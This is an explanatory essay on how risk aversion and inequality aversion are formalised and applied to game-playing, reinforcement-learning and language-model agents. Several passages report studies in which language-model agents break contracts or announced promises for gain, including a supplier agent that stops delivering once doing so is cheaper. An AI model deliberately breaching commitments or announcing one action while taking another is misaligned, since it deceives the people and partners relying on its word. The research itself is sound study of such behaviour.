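# Modelling risk aversion and inequality aversion in artificial agents

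## What does it mean for an artificial agent to be averse to risk or to inequality?

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff. Someone who takes 50 dollars over a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing is risk-averse. Inequality aversion, which many papers call inequity aversion, is a dislike of outcomes in which some people end up with more than others. Economists developed short formulas for both to describe human choices. Computer scientists have since used them to build software agents that act cautiously or share fairly, and to describe how large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) choose when they trade, negotiate or play games.

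### Payoff and utility

A payoff is what an agent materially receives from an outcome, such as money, points or apples. Utility is the number an agent acts as if it maximises. The two differ when the agent cares about anything besides its own payoff. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) describe player i as maximising a function Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) rather than πᵢ alone, where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two players' payoffs. In the ultimatum experiment, for example, one person proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject a lopsided offer, which lowers their payoff but raises their utility, because they prefer nothing for both to a little for themselves and a lot for the other.

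Utility once meant something like satisfaction. The economist Paul Samuelson redefined it in 1938, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* now defines an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. Theorists made the definition deliberately circular so that it would fit a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country, and it fits a program equally well. Calling a program risk-averse therefore describes a pattern in its choices and does not imply that it worries.

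Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, disputes the definition, arguing that choices cannot define a player's preferences within game theory. One difficulty is that players choose actions, but outcomes depend on what everybody does, so an action reflects beliefs about the others as well as preferences. For example, an agent may refuse to cooperate because it wants the larger share or because it expects betrayal.

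In the standard theory, an agent facing uncertain outcomes multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected utility. Suppose an agent's utility is 0 for nothing, 7 for 50 dollars and 10 for 100 dollars. A coin flip between nothing and 100 dollars has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, which is less than 7, so the agent takes a sure 50 dollars instead. The first 50 dollars add 7 units of utility and the next 50 add only 3, and in this theory risk aversion consists entirely of this decline in added utility. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If 50 dollars had a utility of 3 instead of 7, the agent would still rank the three sums the same way, but it would choose the coin flip.

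In the power-utility formula, a single parameter sets how strongly the utility curve flattens. Inequality aversion needs a different kind of formula because it concerns other people's payoffs. The best-known one, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, starts with the agent's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for each gap between that payoff and someone else's.

### A game with a dilemma in it

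In game theory, a game is a situation in which an agent's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) sets it in a joint enterprise where Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
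| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 7 by working hard and 8 by slacking. If he slacks, she gets 5 by working hard and 6 by slacking. Low effort gives her more whatever he does, so it is her dominant strategy, and the same is true for him. So both slack and get 6, although each would get 7 if both worked hard. The pair (low, low) is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by switching alone.

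This is one kind of social dilemma, a situation in which all agents do better if all cooperate, but each gains by not cooperating or fears cooperating alone. In the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin also discuss, the obstacle to cooperation is fear. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other is chasing the stag and 7 if not, while a lone stag hunter gets 0. Both (stag, stag) and (rabbits, rabbits) are Nash equilibria, and neither action is dominant. A hunter who cares only about the average payoff should go for the stag only if the chance that the other does so is above seven in eight. Uncertainty about what other agents will do is strategic risk, as opposed to the risk in a coin flip.

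The reasoning about Susan assumed that she maximises the numbers in the table. It can fail if those numbers are only payoffs. Suppose she dislikes being three points ahead of Roberto so much that 8 against his 5 is worth less to her than 7 each. Then her best response to high effort from Roberto is high effort, and slacking is no longer dominant. Something like this may be common among people. Fehr and Charness report that many experimental subjects cooperate even where defecting always earns more money, and Farrell and Rabin take the evidence to suggest that a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes is a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. Fehr and Charness decline to call their experiments games in the strict sense because an experimenter knows the payoffs but not the preferences.

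### Reward, policy and prompt

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. After the agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds of trial and error, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more total reward become more likely. The designer writes the reward and can therefore build an aversion into it, for instance by rewarding an agent for the apples it gathers minus a penalty for every apple it gathers beyond what its neighbours do. The utility function that best summarises the agent's choices may still differ from the reward function the designer wrote, because training can stop early or miss situations that come up later.

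Language models are also trained with rewards, but a model acting as a negotiator usually has a goal stated in a prompt rather than a reward function. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract as customer and supplier, and separately had them carry out such contracts over eleven simulated weeks, with the plain instruction to maximise utility. The models violated contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes. Prohibiting the models from defecting first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the range to between 2.8 and 13.1% without any retraining. A utility function fitted to such an agent therefore describes the model together with its prompt, and may not hold if the prompt changes.

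### Describing, designing, explaining

Researchers put the same formulas to three uses, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

To describe an agent, a researcher offers it many choices, finds the parameter values that best reproduce its decisions, and then checks whether the same values predict decisions left out of the fitting. The check matters because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. Fehr and Charness argue that a good model of human subjects should explain both why people give money to passive strangers and why they accept very unequal splits when several of them compete for one offer, without assuming new preferences for each experiment. Simple altruism and simple envy both fail this test. Economists also use utility theory to work out how a rational agent ought to choose. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the theory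 describes how people do choose only when combined with the hypothesis that they are largely rational. Using it to describe a language model requires separate evidence that the model is largely rational.

An engineer can build risk or inequality aversion into an agent by writing its formula into the reward or the prompt. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list inequity aversion among the built-in motivations that have improved cooperation in simulated social dilemmas, though they caution that it may be unrealistic to assume anyone can always adjust agents' objectives. Such results show what happens when an agent has the aversion, but they are not evidence that a language model, which nobody built that way, chooses by the same formula.

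Explaining a particular act is harder than either. Suppose an agent in Susan's position works hard. It may dislike being ahead, or place some value on its partner's payoff. It may reason that a partner built on the same model will make the same choice, a possibility Hammond and colleagues also discuss. Or it may have misread the table. In one exchange from *From Apology to Action* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude described a pair of choices as cooperation when the rules of the game made them mutual defection. An inequality-averse utility function could fit the act in each of these cases. To show that inequality aversion was the cause, an experimenter would have to vary the inequality while holding the agent's own payoffs fixed, and see whether the act changed.

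### Promises, penalties and cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin think Susan and Roberto would clearly fail if they tried to resolve their dilemma by talking. "I will put in high effort" is cheap talk, a message that does not reduce the sender's payoff, is not binding and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's promise is neither, because she gains by slacking if Roberto works hard, and she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do.

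Cheap talk can still be useful in other games. If two friends care only about eating at the same restaurant, one can settle the matter by saying "I'm going to the one on the corner." This statement is self-committing, because the speaker will want to go there if believed, and self-signalling, because the speaker wants to be believed only if he plans to go there. In the stag hunt, "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to believe it, for a payoff of 8 instead of 7. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would help there anyway.

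A commitment, as Hammond and colleagues define it, is stronger because the agent binds itself so that breaking its word is impossible or carries a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a military example of each. Cortez burned his ships on landing in Mexico, so his soldiers could no longer retreat. Armies that shoot deserters leave desertion possible but make it dangerous. By contrast, suppose a neighbour helps build a house in return for a promise of help with the next one. If nobody enforces the promise, the owner of the finished house can break it.

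If both players in the prisoner's dilemma promise high effort and slacking carries a fine of more than 1 point, slacking yields less than 7 against a hard worker and less than 5 against a slacker, so high effort becomes dominant. If only Susan binds herself to high effort, Roberto slacks and gets 8, while she gets 5. A binding commitment therefore helps her only if he makes one too, or if hers is conditional on his.

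Designers of artificial agents have tried versions of all of these. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, put pairs of language models on a board where each move uses up a coloured chip and each player lacks one of the colours. In the standard version, the players trade chips directly. In a version called Pay-for-Partner, they instead promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but these promises aren't binding. In another version, they sign a contract first, and the software transfers the chip automatically. A player who has run out of chips when the transfer is due gets a score of zero. Because players can't refuse a transfer, this penalty falls only on those who don't have the chips to make it.

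*Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) describes "levelled commitment" contracts, which fix in advance what each party must pay to leave. These contracts can make agreements worthwhile that would be inefficient if nobody could leave. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that payments and penalties directly alter the agents' incentives, which may not be feasible, and favours binding the agents' actions instead.

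### Breaking a promise on purpose

Commitment breaking means taking an action other than the one announced or agreed. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the temptation to do so as the highest payoff an agent could get by changing its action while everyone else keeps their word, minus the payoff it would get by keeping its word too. After both players have promised high effort, Susan's temptation is 8 − 7 = 1.

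A breach is strategic, as the term is used here, only if the agent could have kept its word and gained by breaking it. Counts of broken promises often don't separate strategic breaches from other failures. In the chip game, promises fail "either intentionally or due to insufficient inventory", and the defection rate that Wyse and colleagues report includes both. Sajja and Zimmermann distinguished them more carefully. Prices in their simulation fluctuate, ingredients spoil and deliveries go missing, so they calculated the probability that a compliant agent could satisfy each contract. The models went on breaching as that probability rose from 55 to 95%. In a clear case of strategic breaking, one supplier, run on Claude Opus 5, delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, and then stopped, having reasoned that losing the payments was cheaper than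 fulfilling the contract.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked models for a private plan before each public announcement, which let them separate breaches already stated in the plan from impulsive ones. A breach can also be strategic without being planned from the start, as when an agent announces its intention honestly, hears what the others intend, and then switches because it gains by doing so.

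The four cells of the payoff table are the same whether or not Susan has promised anything. An outcome-based utility function, which depends only on who ends up with what, therefore gives each cell the same value in either case, however averse to risk or inequality Susan is. A promise could still matter by changing what each player expects of the other, but breaking it does not in itself lower Susan's utility. The nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* departed from the announcements assigned to them in 56.6% of scenarios. Can aversion to risk, inequality, or both explain why an agent announces one action and takes another? Where it can't, what besides payoffs has to go into the utility function?

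## How is risk aversion written down, and what does it do when the risk is another agent?

Suppose an agent can take 40 points for sure or flip a coin for 100 points or nothing. The flip yields 50 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent flips because it cares only about the average. A risk-averse agent may prefer the 40. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble, so an agent takes the 40 if its certainty equivalent for the flip is below 40. Researchers use several formulas for risk aversion, which can imply the same choice here but different choices for other gambles.

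### Power and exponential utility

The most common formula is power utility:

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), or u(x) = ln x when ρ = 1

Here x is the payoff, and ρ sets how quickly additional payoff loses value. At ρ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral. At ρ = 0.5 its utility is 2√x, but we can use √x because doubling every utility changes no choices. The coin flip then has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. A sure 25 has the same utility, so the flip is worth 25 to this agent, and it takes the sure 40 instead. For any ρ below 1, the certainty equivalent of the flip is 100 × (½)^(1/(1−ρ)). The certainty equivalent falls to 40 when ρ is about 0.24, and every agent with a higher ρ takes the sure payoff.

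Power utility can produce extreme choices when a payoff might be zero. At ρ = 1, utility is the logarithm of the payoff, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent would take a single point for sure over a 99% chance of 100 points and a 1% chance of nothing. Agents in games often score zero. A researcher can avoid the problem by adding a constant to every payoff, but the size of the constant then affects how cautious the agent is.

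Exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−τx), avoids the problem. Its certainty equivalent is −(1/τ) × ln E[e^(−τx)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. With τ = 0.01 the coin flip is worth about 38, and the agent takes the 40 whenever τ is above roughly 0.008. Adding 1,000 points to every outcome leaves an exponential agent's choices unchanged, while multiplying every outcome by 1,000 makes it far more cautious. A power-utility agent makes the same choices when every outcome is multiplied by 1,000, but adding 1,000 points to every outcome makes it nearly risk-neutral about small gambles.

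### Variance and worst cases

Engineers often skip the utility curve and subtract a penalty for risk from the average payoff. The simplest version is mean minus variance, E[x] − γ × Var(x). The coin flip has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so an agent with γ above 0.004 takes the guaranteed 40. Variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones, which can lead to silly choices. With γ = 0.005, a coin flip for 1,000 points or nothing scores 500 − 0.005 × 250,000 = −750, so the agent would give up points to avoid a flip in which it cannot lose any.

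Conditional value at risk is the average payoff in the worst cases, and the designer chooses what share of cases counts as the worst. If the share is 10%, the coin flip scores zero, because the payoff is zero in all of those cases. If it is 80%, the worst cases are 50 zeros and 30 hundreds out of every 100 flips, which average 37.5. An agent takes the 40 unless the share is more than about 83%. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, entropic value at risk, which is the average payoff under the least favourable probabilities within a fixed distance of the true ones. If the distance is zero, this is the ordinary average, and as the distance grows it approaches the worst possible payoff.

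### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory in 1979, and revised it in 1992, to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They are loss-averse, meaning a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

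In the 1992 version, with the median estimates from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 50% chance gets about 42%. With these numbers the coin flip is worth about 37, so a typical subject takes the 40. If the subject already thinks of the 40 as theirs, the same flip becomes an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, and they refuse it by a much wider margin. The caution can reverse with losses, and the same numbers predict that people will prefer an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50.

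None of the earlier formulas can produce this dependence on the reference point, because they take only final payoffs as input. Including it is more realistic, but requires extra parameters and a choice of reference point. A person's reference point might be today's bank balance, but for a program that starts each game at zero, the researcher has to assume one.

### Rabin's objection

The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that a utility curve over total wealth can't explain caution about small gambles. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 however rich they were, such a curve implies that they would also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount, however large.

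To see why, suppose someone with wealth w refuses the small gamble. The 110 dollars above w must then add less utility than the 100 dollars below it. Because the utility curve flattens as wealth grows, a dollar at w + 110 must be worth less than 100/110 of a dollar at w − 100. So the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh every 210 dollars. After 21,000 dollars, it has fallen by that fraction 100 times, to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. Further winnings add almost no utility, so no prize can make up for losing 1,000 dollars.

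James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on total wealth, and that Rabin's argument fails if utility depends on the income from each gamble instead. Rabin himself, with Richard Thaler, favoured loss aversion as the explanation. Someone with the prospect-theory numbers above turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, because losses weigh more than twice as much as gains, but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining 3,000. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano disputed Rabin's premise, arguing that there is little reason to believe people would turn down the small gamble at *every* level of wealth.

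I find no single winner among these for artificial agents, but the first reply describes what most researchers do anyway.

They apply the formula to the points at stake in one game and ignore whatever the agent has earned elsewhere. If the square-root agent counted 10,000 points of existing wealth, the coin flip would be worth 49.94 to it instead of 25, and an agent with that wealth would need a ρ of more than 80 to take the 40. A ρ estimated from small gambles in one game is therefore a poor predictor of how the same agent would handle large ones.

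### When the risk is a partner

The probabilities of a coin flip are known and fixed, but a partner's behaviour may change as the partner learns or tries to guess what the agent will do. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of risk separately because the environment's randomness stays the same during training, while the risk from other agents changes with their strategies.

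In a simplified stag hunt, a risk-averse agent needs more confidence in its partner before it will cooperate. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If p is the probability that the partner hunts the stag, hunting the stag yields 4p on average, so a risk-neutral agent should do it only if p is above 75%. An agent with square-root utility compares p × √4 with √3, and needs p to be above about 87%. As ρ approaches 1, the required p approaches 100%.

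Risk-averse agents still have an equilibrium in which both hunt stag, because an agent that is sure of its partner faces no risk. Risk aversion only raises the amount of trust the agents need to reach that equilibrium and stay in it.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) presents an early version of this idea, in which agents maximise their mean payoff minus γ times the variance caused by other agents' actions. Every agent must give every action at least a small probability, so no agent can rule out a partner's mistake. The paper's motivating example has two cars stuck behind slow tractors. Each driver gets 5 if both stay in lane. If only one overtakes, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 0. If both overtake, each gets −50. When the other driver almost always stays in lane, overtaking has a much higher average payoff,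 but its variance is 47.6, compared with 0.32 for staying. A γ above about 0.32 is enough to keep the agent in its lane.

Slumbers and colleagues then trained agents in a simulated driving task based on this example. Over 50 test episodes, pairs of risk-averse agents crashed 5.5 times on average and reached their destination 46 times. Agents trained with the five comparison methods crashed between 38.5 and 43 times. The risk-averse agents waited for the oncoming lane to clear before overtaking, and they also earned the highest average reward.

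The same method had a different effect in a grid-world stag hunt. The comparison agents caught 26 to 29 stags on average, while the risk-averse agents caught 0.48 and gathered plants instead. Stags gored the risk-averse agents 5.65 times on average, more often than they gored four of the five comparison groups, even though gathering plants was supposed to be the safe choice. The plant gatherers looked safer when the researchers paired them with stag hunters trained by another method. The hunters kept attacking without help and got gored, while the gatherers did not join in.

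### Risk-averse equilibria

A Nash equilibrium can be very hard to compute, even with two players, and people often don't play one. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, propose an alternative, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. It combines risk aversion with bounded rationality, meaning that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

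Risk aversion is represented by an imaginary adversary. When an agent evaluates a strategy, the adversary changes the partner's behaviour to hurt the agent as much as possible, but is penalised for departing from what the partner really does. A parameter τ controls the penalty, which is weaker when τ is larger. As τ approaches zero, the penalty prevents any change and the agent is risk-neutral. As τ grows, the agent prepares for the worst case.

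In the stag hunt above, an agent with τ = 0.5 might have a partner who hunts stag 90% of the time. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the adversary lowers the 90% to about 55%. Hunting stag then yields 2.2 on average, and adding back the adversary's penalty of 0.8 gives about 3.0, just enough to match hare. Exponential utility with the same τ gives exactly this number, because this kind of imagined adversary and an exponential utility curve describe the same agent.

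The agent in this model is averse to randomness in its partner's choices and in the environment, but not in its own choices. This exception matters because an equilibrium might not exist if agents also disliked the uncertainty from their own mixed strategies.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that agents can find one of these equilibria with simple learning rules if they are cautious enough and noisy enough. For two players and certain common choices of penalty, the condition is ε₁ε₂ ≥ 1/(τ₁τ₂), where ε measures how noisy each player's choices are. The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a designer can pick the parameters without knowing the game. Neither caution nor noise gives this guarantee alone. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the result to two-player games with no fixed end, if the agents don't put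 too much weight on the distant future.

The model can also reproduce how people play. Mazumdar and colleagues took 13 games from laboratory experiments and found parameters that matched the average strategies to within 1% while still satisfying the condition. In one of these games, whose payoffs are given in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024), one player chooses between an action that pays 200 or 160 and an action that pays 370 or 10, so caution could clearly affect the choice. But a two-player, two-action game has only two average frequencies to match, and the model has four parameters to match them with, a risk parameter and a noise parameter for each player. The close fit therefore shows that the model is flexible enough to describe people's play, but not that parameters from one game would predict play in another.

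In a longer game, two agents move on a grid with a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, or 0.5 when the agents are near each other. An agent that falls off loses 2 points and can make no further progress, while one that reaches its goal gains 1 point. When the second agent was more risk-averse and less noisy, it stayed away from the cliff rather than trying for its goal. When it was bolder, it reached its goal, and the first agent waited for it to pass. These are only two illustrative runs, but they show that one agent's caution can change what is safe for the other.

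### Caution as a remedy for free-riding

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to teamwork. Each agent receives a shared reward minus the cost of its own effort, so each does better when the other does the work.

Qu and colleagues' simplest game has two players, and the team succeeds if at least one contributes. Success is worth 1 to each player and contributing costs 0.4. A contributor gets 0.6 for sure, while a player who does nothing gets 1 if the partner contributes and 0 otherwise. With risk-neutral but slightly noisy players, this game has three equilibria, and in two of them one player makes most of the contributions. As the players become more risk-averse, these two equilibria move closer to the third, balanced one and eventually merge with it. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that,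 in two-player games with symmetric payoffs, for any given gap between the players' effort costs, enough risk aversion rules out every equilibrium with a larger gap. The worst thing a free-rider can imagine its partner doing is to stop working, and the free-rider has the most to lose if that happens.

In another example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away. Each robot loses half the square of its own force plus half the square of the distance by which they miss. Risk-neutral robots push with an average force of 1/3 each and fall short. With the noise parameter at 1, risk-averse robots with τ = 1 push with an average force of 0.4 each, which is the best level for both. As τ approaches 2, the average force approaches 0.5, which is enough to reach the target on average, but the robots lose more from the extra force than they gain from getting closer. Risk aversion always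 increases the shared reward in this class of games, but past some point it lowers each robot's total reward.

To train agents this way in larger environments, Qu and colleagues gave each agent an adversary. This second program plays the partner's role during training and tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partner's behaviour. The researchers compared this method with independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns to maximise its own reward.

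In a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, agents earned 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, and lost 0.2 for each move and 2 for each collision. In all 30 training runs, standard training produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and let the other do the work. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, two free-riders could end up together, and scores fell sharply. With risk-averse training, both agents worked, total reward was higher, and agents still performed well with new partners. Free-riding disappeared as τ increased, as the theory predicts.

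The method also helped in tasks that the theorems don't cover. In a game of tag, risk-averse chasers did slightly worse with their training partners but much better with unfamiliar partners and runners. In a simulated warehouse, risk-averse robots trained in teams of four kept delivering goods in teams of ten, where the standard robots collided more. Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to solve school maths problems by debating in pairs. The share of problems that both models got right rose in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

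Caution may not explain all of these gains. An adversary also exposes the agent to a wider range of partners, and that variety alone could help. In the kitchen game, Qu and colleagues' method did substantially better than one established method that trains agents with varied partners. This makes variety alone a less likely explanation in that game, but the debate results don't settle the question.

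### Caution as a threat to cooperation

Ganguly and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study what makes agents stop hunting the stag together once they have learned to do so. A partner that is still learning sometimes tries hare as exploration, and the agent can't distinguish this from a partner that has given up on the stag. If the agent's confidence that its partner will hunt the stag drops below the threshold, stag is no longer the better choice, and further learning moves the agent towards hare.

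Ganguly and colleagues show that making the agents risk-averse, as a designer might do to protect them, makes the problem worse. Their cautious agent subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average payoff. The payoff from hunting hare doesn't vary, so only hunting stag loses value. In the simplified stag hunt above, an agent that subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation must be about 84% confident that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same, up from 75%. If its partner hunts stag 80% of the time, this agent would stop cooperating, while a risk-neutral agent would continue.

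The paper tested five attitudes to risk over 200 episodes, with partners that behaved randomly 0, 20 or 40% of the time. With partners that were random 40% of the time, the risk-averse agents ended with about a 50% probability of hunting the stag, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%. This supports the argument about caution but fits less well with the paper's other claim, that risk-neutral agents lose cooperation when their partners are noisy.

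The proposed remedy is to make the agent cautious in how it learns rather than averse to risky rewards. When the partner is unpredictable, the agent makes smaller updates after hunting the stag, so a few odd moves by the partner don't change its strategy. In a separate test of 3,000 episodes against a randomly varying opponent, agents that made these smaller updates settled on the stag. Agents with the opposite setting settled on hare, and ordinary PPO hunted the stag about 63% of the time.

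The paper labels the damped agents risk-seeking in this test, although it labels the same positive setting risk-averse in the other one. It also overstates some of the predicted benefits. For a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it reports that damping lowers the required confidence from 70% to 58%, but its own formula gives 68%. The argument that caution about payoffs discourages stag hunting is stronger than the case for the remedy, because it can be checked by hand and doesn't depend on these labels or figures.

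### What is the agent cautious about?

The two papers disagree because they differ in which action exposes the agent to risk from its partner, not because they use different formulas. In a one-shot stag hunt, the partner's choice is the only source of risk, so both kinds of agent are averse to the same thing.

| Game | Cooperating pays | The alternative pays | Caution favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 or 0 | 3 | hare |
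| One contributor is enough | 0.6 | 1 or 0 | contributing |
| Overtaking | 5 or 0 | 20 or −50 | staying in lane |

Risk aversion makes an agent less willing to depend on its partner. This ends cooperation in the stag hunt, where hunting stag requires the partner's help, but produces it in the contribution game, where free-riding relies on the partner contributing. In the contribution game, a risk-neutral agent free-rides once it is more than 60% confident that its partner will contribute, while a risk-averse agent with square-root utility does so only above about 77%.

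If this explanation is right, the model that stopped free-riding should also discourage stag hunting, and it does. In the simplified stag hunt, an agent with τ = 0.5 needs to be about 90% confident that its partner will hunt the stag before it does so itself, while a risk-neutral agent needs only 75%. Slumbers and colleagues had already found both effects with a single formula, as their cautious agents drove considerately but also abandoned the stag.

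In other games, caution about a partner makes no difference. In Susan and Roberto's joint enterprise, low effort gives Susan one more point than high effort whatever Roberto does, so she would choose low effort under any increasing utility curve, however risk-averse she is. If she does work hard, she must care about something other than her own payoff.

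## How is inequality aversion written down?

Susan might work hard because she dislikes being ahead of Roberto. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), expressed this kind of dislike in a formula that much later work has adopted. For two players it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is player i's payoff and xⱼ is the other player's. Player i loses α units of utility for each point they are behind, or β units for each point they are ahead. Economists call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. The guilt parameter is distinct from guilt aversion, which is a dislike of disappointing other people's expectations.

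If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 7 by working hard too and 8 − 3β by slacking, so she works hard if β is above 1/3. If he slacks, she gets 5 − 3α by working hard, which is always worse than the 6 she gets by slacking. When β is above 1/3, the dilemma therefore becomes a kind of stag hunt for Susan. With α and β both at 0.5, she must be at least 83% confident that Roberto will work hard before she does too. If α is 1 instead, she must be 89% confident, because she has more to lose by working hard alone.

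For n players, the formula averages the gaps:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n−1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over all the other players. Suppose a player has 10 points and the others have 4, 10 and 16. Averaged over the three others, the player is behind by 2 points and ahead by 2 points, so with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 the utility is 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5. Gaps between the other players don't affect this player's utility. In games with many moves, where rewards arrive at different times, designers of learning agents compare smoothed running totals instead.

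Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing with the size of the group, but it has the odd effect of making a rich player less willing to give when there are more poor players. A rich player facing one poor player gives money away if β is above 1/2. If there are five poor players, giving a point to one of them narrows that gap by 2 and the other four by 1 each, an average of 6/5, so β must be above 5/6. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, asks whether people are really less likely to help disaster victims just because there are more of them.

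### Limits on the parameters

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They rely on an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which subjects strongly disliked earning less than a comparison person. Many also disliked earning more, but less strongly. This asymmetry resembles loss aversion, with equality as the reference point.

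They also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they would barely change the outcomes of the games in the paper. A person with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer, since giving it narrows the gap by two dollars. A person with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to narrow the gap by one dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

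α has no upper limit. Someone with α = 4 would give up $1 to destroy $1.25 of a richer person's money. Some people reject offers so close to an equal split that their α must be about this high.

### Dividing ten points

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Suppose a dictator with 10 points gives away s, where s is at most 5. The dictator keeps 10 − s and is ahead by 10 − 2s, so the dictator's utility is

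(10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

The dictator's utility rises with s, the amount given away, only if β is above 1/2. With β = 0.6, keeping everything has a utility of 4 and splitting equally has a utility of 5. With β = 0.25, the utilities are 7.5 and 5. The dictator therefore either keeps everything or gives away exactly half.

In a dictator game experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their formula doesn't explain the gifts in between. A penalty that rises faster as the gap widens would allow gifts of 2 or 3 points, but would make the formula harder to use.

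In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts an offer of s, below 5, is behind by 10 − 2s and gets a utility of s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, for a utility of 0, so the responder rejects any offer below

s = 10α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 2.5 for α = 0.5 and 3.33 for α = 1. It approaches 5 as α grows but never reaches it, so every responder accepts an equal split.

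A selfish proposer who knew the responder's α would offer just enough to avoid rejection, so a generous offer is weak evidence of a high β. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%.

Envy has no such effect when responders compete. Suppose a proposer offers two responders 0.3 out of 10, which goes to one of those who accept. If one responder is sure to accept, the other can't prevent a very unequal outcome by refusing. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, receiving the 0.3 has a utility of −4.49, while watching the rival receive it has a utility of −5. Even a very envious responder therefore does better by accepting.

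### Paying into a common pot

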